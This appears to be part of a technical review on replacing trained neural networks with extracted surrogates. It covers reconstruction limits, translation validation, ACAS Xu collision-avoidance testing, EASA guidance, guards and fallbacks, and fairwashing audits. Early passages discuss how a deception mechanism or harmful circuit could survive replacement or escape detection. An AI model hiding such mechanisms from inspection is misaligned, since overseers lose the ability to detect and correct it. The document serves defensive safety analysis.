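Bushnaq and colleagues describe good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for finding a network's real mechanisms. It is necessary because a replacement that changes the output must have missed part of the computation or added something false. To show why it isn't sufficient, they imagine a decomposition with a separate piece for every training input. Each piece produces the right output for its own input and counts as unimportant for all the others. The reconstruction would be perfect on the training inputs, but the pieces would form a lookup table that contains nothing about how the network works and fails on new inputs.

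Requiring the unimportant pieces to be harmless in any combination rules out this lookup table, because switching on pieces made for other inputs would disrupt the output. But the researchers don't know how strict this requirement should be. Even in a good decomposition, a thorough search might combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. The high KL divergences are therefore a reason to doubt the decomposition, but they don't by themselves show that it is wrong.

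Transcoders have the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the one it replaces, and so make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. When they tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters, nearly everything at the scrambled words was reconstruction error, which they couldn't interpret. The features had failed to capture the computation on the sort of unusual prompt that matters in a safety investigation.

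Finding no mechanism for deception in a replacement model doesn't show that the source network has none. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what was examined, for example that no deception circuit was found among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

The backup route for quotation marks shows how easily a harmful mechanism could survive an attempt to remove it. If closing a quotation had been the harmful behaviour, finding and removing both attention heads in the circuit would still have left the behaviour in place on 98% of the prompts.

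After a partial replacement, much of the source network still runs. The language models with Python programs keep all their MLPs and most of their original attention heads, and the models with transcoders keep all their attention heads. A harmful mechanism in any of those parts would still be active.

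## What evidence and safeguards would justify the replacement?

The evidence a developer needs depends on whether the task has a specification. If it does, the surrogate must meet it, and agreement with the source network may hardly matter. If it doesn't, the network is the only standard, and an accurate copy will reproduce its mistakes. In both cases, testing will probably miss some errors, so developers also need a way to catch them while the surrogate is in use.

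### Specification or source network?

People train a network to get correct outputs, so a replacement for the email classifier should not reproduce its mistake of accepting "25.net". Evidence that a replacement meets a specification also lasts longer than evidence that it matches the network. For example, the proof that the extracted binary adder works stays valid even if someone retrains the network it came from.

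The argument for matching the network is that specifications usually leave things out. A surrogate can meet every written requirement and still do much worse than the network in situations nobody thought to specify. The network may have handled those situations for years, and people and other software may have adapted to its behaviour.

Developers can both verify the surrogate against whatever requirements exist and compare it with the network on everything else, investigating any disagreements. The surrogate should follow the requirements wherever they determine the correct answer. Elsewhere, a disagreement with the network is a reason for caution, even if the surrogate's answer looks better.

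### Checking each translation

Compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions for a processor, raise a similar problem. Proving that a compiler always translates correctly is very hard, and every new release would need a new proof. Translation validation, proposed in 1998, instead checks each translation after the compiler produces it. If the check catches every bad translation, even a faulty compiler can be used safely.

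The same idea applies to extraction. If a separate check covers the program itself, nobody has to trust the genetic algorithm or language model that wrote it.

*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) applies translation validation to neural decompilers, models that turn a program's machine instructions back into readable code. The tool compares each function the model writes with a less readable version from a conventional decompiler, and uses an SMT solver to try to prove that the two do the same thing. It finished 90.1% of its checks on a realistic set of functions in under a second.

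The tool returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". Some functions that get the second result are correct, but the tool couldn't prove it. A developer who rejects every function with that result loses some good translations, which is usually better than accepting a bad one.

Loops are the hardest part to compare, so the tool matches each loop in one version with a loop in the other. If a language model writes the code, users can ask it to keep the original loops, which makes the check easier. Researchers could also design extraction methods to produce programs whose parts correspond to parts of the network.

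The conventional decompiler used as a reference can also make errors, such as treating a 32-bit number as a 64-bit one. These errors are mostly well understood, so Dramko and colleagues designed the tool to tolerate them. A network's errors are rarely so predictable, and a developer can't specify in advance which ones a checker should ignore.

Translation validation also requires a translation to preserve the original program's behaviour, and most extracted programs don't fully preserve the network's. Their developers would have to declare a smaller domain on which the program and the network agree, or rely on statistical evidence.

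### Collision avoidance in a closed loop

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a useful precedent because researchers have checked a replacement for it in several ways. Its designers computed a table of the best turn for each combination of positions, speeds and headings. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes how 45 small networks, using less than 3 MB, could replace the 2 GB table. Here the networks are the replacement, and the table is both the original system and the specification.

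Much of the later research checked the networks' answers to single inputs. For instance, the network should command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. To speed up this check, *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* used even smaller networks as stand-ins for 27 of the originals. Nine of the stand-ins failed, but that didn't show whether their originals would fail too.

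Passing such checks doesn't prove that aircraft will avoid each other, because each turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore tested the networks in a closed loop, together with equations for how the aircraft move. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

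1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups. The first attempt had about 1.27 million.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible command.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and keep the positions where they give that command.
4. Repeat until no positions are left or the aircraft are too far apart for the system to be active. In the second case, the method has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near-collision.

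The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. The networks also failed on these encounters without the rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Random simulation was much less effective. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and the gap was shrinking, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near-collisions. In all of these, the aircraft under the system's control flew at 343 feet per second or less. The backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second. A developer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

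Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the system with rounded inputs is safe at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. Their method works for networks of any size or design because it only needs to run them on a finite number of rounded inputs. But the proof applies only if the deployed system rounds its inputs in the same way.

Some of these failures may not come from replacing the table. In one encounter, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to escape. The table might well fail there too, but Bak and Tran analysed only the networks. In another, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the failure.

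Developers who use a surrogate to control some other system need to test the two together and test for the outcome they care about. Perfect agreement with the table would not have been enough if the table itself allowed collisions.

### Storing every known error

If developers can list every input, they can correct every disagreement. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. They trained networks to imitate the systems' tables, ran them on every grid point, and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system first checks for a stored answer and runs the network only if there is none.

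| System | Grid points | Network correct | Size of networks and stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, but a worse network requires more stored answers. Real positions and speeds usually fall between grid points. The system rounds them to the nearest point, while the original tables blend the values of neighbouring points, so the system and the tables can give different advice.

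Earlier researchers avoided this gap by dividing part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and storing table entries for every box where a verifier couldn't confirm that the network agreed with the table. Their guarantee covers the space inside the boxes, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

The simplified systems may not need networks at all. A plain list with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks and stored answers together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the plain list would take only about 17 MiB with half a byte per point, which is enough to record one of nine commands. Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which has roughly 1.2 billion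 grid points per network.

Even there, binary decision diagrams are an alternative to a network. These are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that merge identical branches. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) uses them to compress the tables without changing any answers. The diagrams can also be used to check safety properties, and they provide an exact counterexample when a property fails. An exact method like this removes the question of fidelity, but it needs a table or program to start from, and nobody has one for most trained networks.

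### What Europe's aviation regulator expects

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance in 2024 on changes made to a trained model before it goes into service. Under the guidance, developers should identify every conversion or optimisation and check how it affects the model's behaviour and performance. They should also list the properties the model must keep, then verify that the changes preserve them. EASA expects this verification to need special methods, such as formal proof, as well as ordinary tests.

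This guidance mainly concerns steps such as changing the file format or the precision of the arithmetic. If a change affects the model's behaviour, developers have to return to the earlier stage of verifying the trained model. A program that matches its network on 90% of inputs would change the behaviour, so under the guidance its developers would probably have to verify it much as they would a new model, and could not rely on the network's approval.

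EASA also asks developers to provide an upper limit on how much worse a model could perform on new inputs than in testing. Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check meets this requirement because it leaves no grid point untested. This is their own interpretation, and their argument doesn't cover inputs between grid points.

In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) proposes that organisations may not have to qualify an AI tool if they fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on its outputs without such checks, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning underlies translation validation, and it would let developers use an unreliable extraction tool as long as they verify the extracted program thoroughly.

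None of this is final regulation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not responded to the public comments by September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A new draft of the guidance (EASA, 2026) adds symbolic AI, which may make it more relevant to extracted rules and programs.

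### Running both before the switch

Before replacing the network, developers can run the surrogate on live inputs while the network still makes every decision. This tests the surrogate on the inputs it will receive in use, and its mistakes do no harm. With 100,000 independent inputs a day, a month without a disagreement would put the upper limit on the disagreement rate at about one in a million.

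When decisions affect later inputs, parallel running doesn't show what the surrogate's decisions would have led to. If the network turned an aircraft right and the surrogate would have turned it left, the log records the disagreement but not what would have happened after the left turn. A surrogate for a controller therefore also needs testing in closed-loop simulation or in a supervised trial in which it makes some real decisions.

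A disagreement log should contain the input, both outputs and the exact versions of the network and the surrogate. Developers can then look for patterns, including ones that involve features they expected to be irrelevant. For example, the indirect-object circuit's worst errors were associated with kisses and necklaces in the input. If developers patch the surrogate in response to a logged disagreement, they need new inputs to test the patch.

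The comparison is worth continuing on a small random sample after the switch. On a service with a million inputs a day, running the network on 1% of them gives 10,000 comparisons. If the disagreement rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the sample would show about 30 disagreements a day instead of about 10, which would be easy to notice.

### Guards and fallbacks

A guard checks each input before the surrogate processes it and sends anything outside the declared domain to a fallback. Control engineers use a related design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the system approaches a dangerous state.

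With an extracted program, the roles are often reversed, so the simple program does the everyday work and the complex source network is the obvious fallback. Falling back to the network preserves the old behaviour on unusual inputs, but it doesn't make that behaviour safe. If developers replaced the network because it might contain a harmful mechanism, they would still be using it on the inputs where such a mechanism is hardest to rule out. A better fallback may then be a person, if there is time to ask one, or a cautious default action, if a safe one exists.

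To see how much depends on the guard, suppose that a share $o$ of inputs is outside the domain and the guard catches a share $c$ of those. The surrogate is wrong on a share $w$ of the ones it misses and on a share $e$ of inputs inside the domain. If the fallback is always right and the guard never stops an input from inside the domain, the total error rate is

$$o(1-c)w + (1-o)e.$$

With 5% of inputs outside the domain, a guard that catches 90% of them, and error rates of 40% outside and 0.1% inside, this gives

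$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.001 = 0.0020 + 0.00095 \approx 0.3\%.$$

About two thirds of the errors come from the 0.5% of inputs that the guard misses. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Total error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30% |
| No guard | 2.10% |
| Surrogate makes half as many errors inside the domain | 0.25% |
| Guard catches 95% instead of 90% | 0.20% |
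| Twice as many inputs are outside the domain | 0.49% |
| Fallback is wrong on 5% of the inputs it receives | 0.52% |

Here, improving the guard helps more than improving the surrogate, and an imperfect fallback can cause almost as many errors as everything else combined. An agreement rate measured inside the domain would not reveal errors caused by the guard or the fallback.

Guards also raise false alarms. If this guard wrongly stopped 2% of the inputs inside the domain, the fallback would receive 64,000 of every million inputs, including 19,000 that the surrogate could have handled. That load may be acceptable if the fallback is a network, but not if it is a person.

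The catch rate is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, unless the domain is as simple as a range of speeds. A guard for "ordinary photographs" has to be a classifier with errors of its own, and its catch rate on known kinds of unusual image may not hold for new kinds. Sometimes checking whether an input is in the domain is as hard as the task itself. For example, the bracket counter works on balanced strings and on strings one flip away from balanced. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is in that domain only if it is balanced, so the guard would have to check the nesting itself.

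### When the source network changes

Developers often retrain or fine-tune their networks. If they chose the surrogate for its fidelity, the old evidence doesn't apply to the new network, even if the new network is just as accurate. They need to extract a new surrogate and repeat the checks, or at least measure whether the old one still agrees closely enough with the network. If they verified the surrogate against a specification, they can keep using it until the specification or the inputs change.

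The need to repeat the checks for each extraction is one of the main reasons to automate them, as translation validation does for each run of a compiler. In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to track versions, control changes and archive what they used, including the data sets and the tools that transformed the data. The record for a surrogate should identify the exact weights the surrogate was extracted from. Any manual fixes need their own tests, because a new extraction could undo the fixes.

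### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

Developers may also have reasons to prefer a misleading surrogate. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes how a company could use an extracted model to make an unfair network look fair. The method searches through many short rule lists that imitate the network and looks for fairer ones. On real datasets, it found lists that matched the network closely but were considerably fairer.

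Suppose a network approves loans for 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. A surrogate copies every decision, except that it also approves another 20% of the second group. It approves 60% of both groups, so the gap disappears. It still agrees with the network on 90% of all applicants, which is enough to pass the threshold that Huang and colleagues used for their extracted programs.

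If the surrogate replaces the network, the smaller gap is real and may be an improvement. The company deceives an auditor if it shows them the surrogate while the network goes on making decisions. Even with a partial replacement, an audit of the surrogate alone would miss the network's unfair decisions if the guard sends it many applicants from the second group. A company could also choose a surrogate that is more profitable and less fair than a network that had passed an audit.

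Checking a surrogate on new people may not reveal that it makes unfair decisions look fair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such surrogates can also make decisions look fair for people outside the group used to build them. The same surrogate can also be used to justify a different network's decisions. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If it varies widely, fidelity places little limit on how fair or unfair the chosen surrogate appears.

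Auditors can make this kind of selection harder by asking developers to fix the selection rule in advance and report the candidates they rejected. Auditors should also test the complete decision system, including its guard and fallback, and compare error rates across groups.
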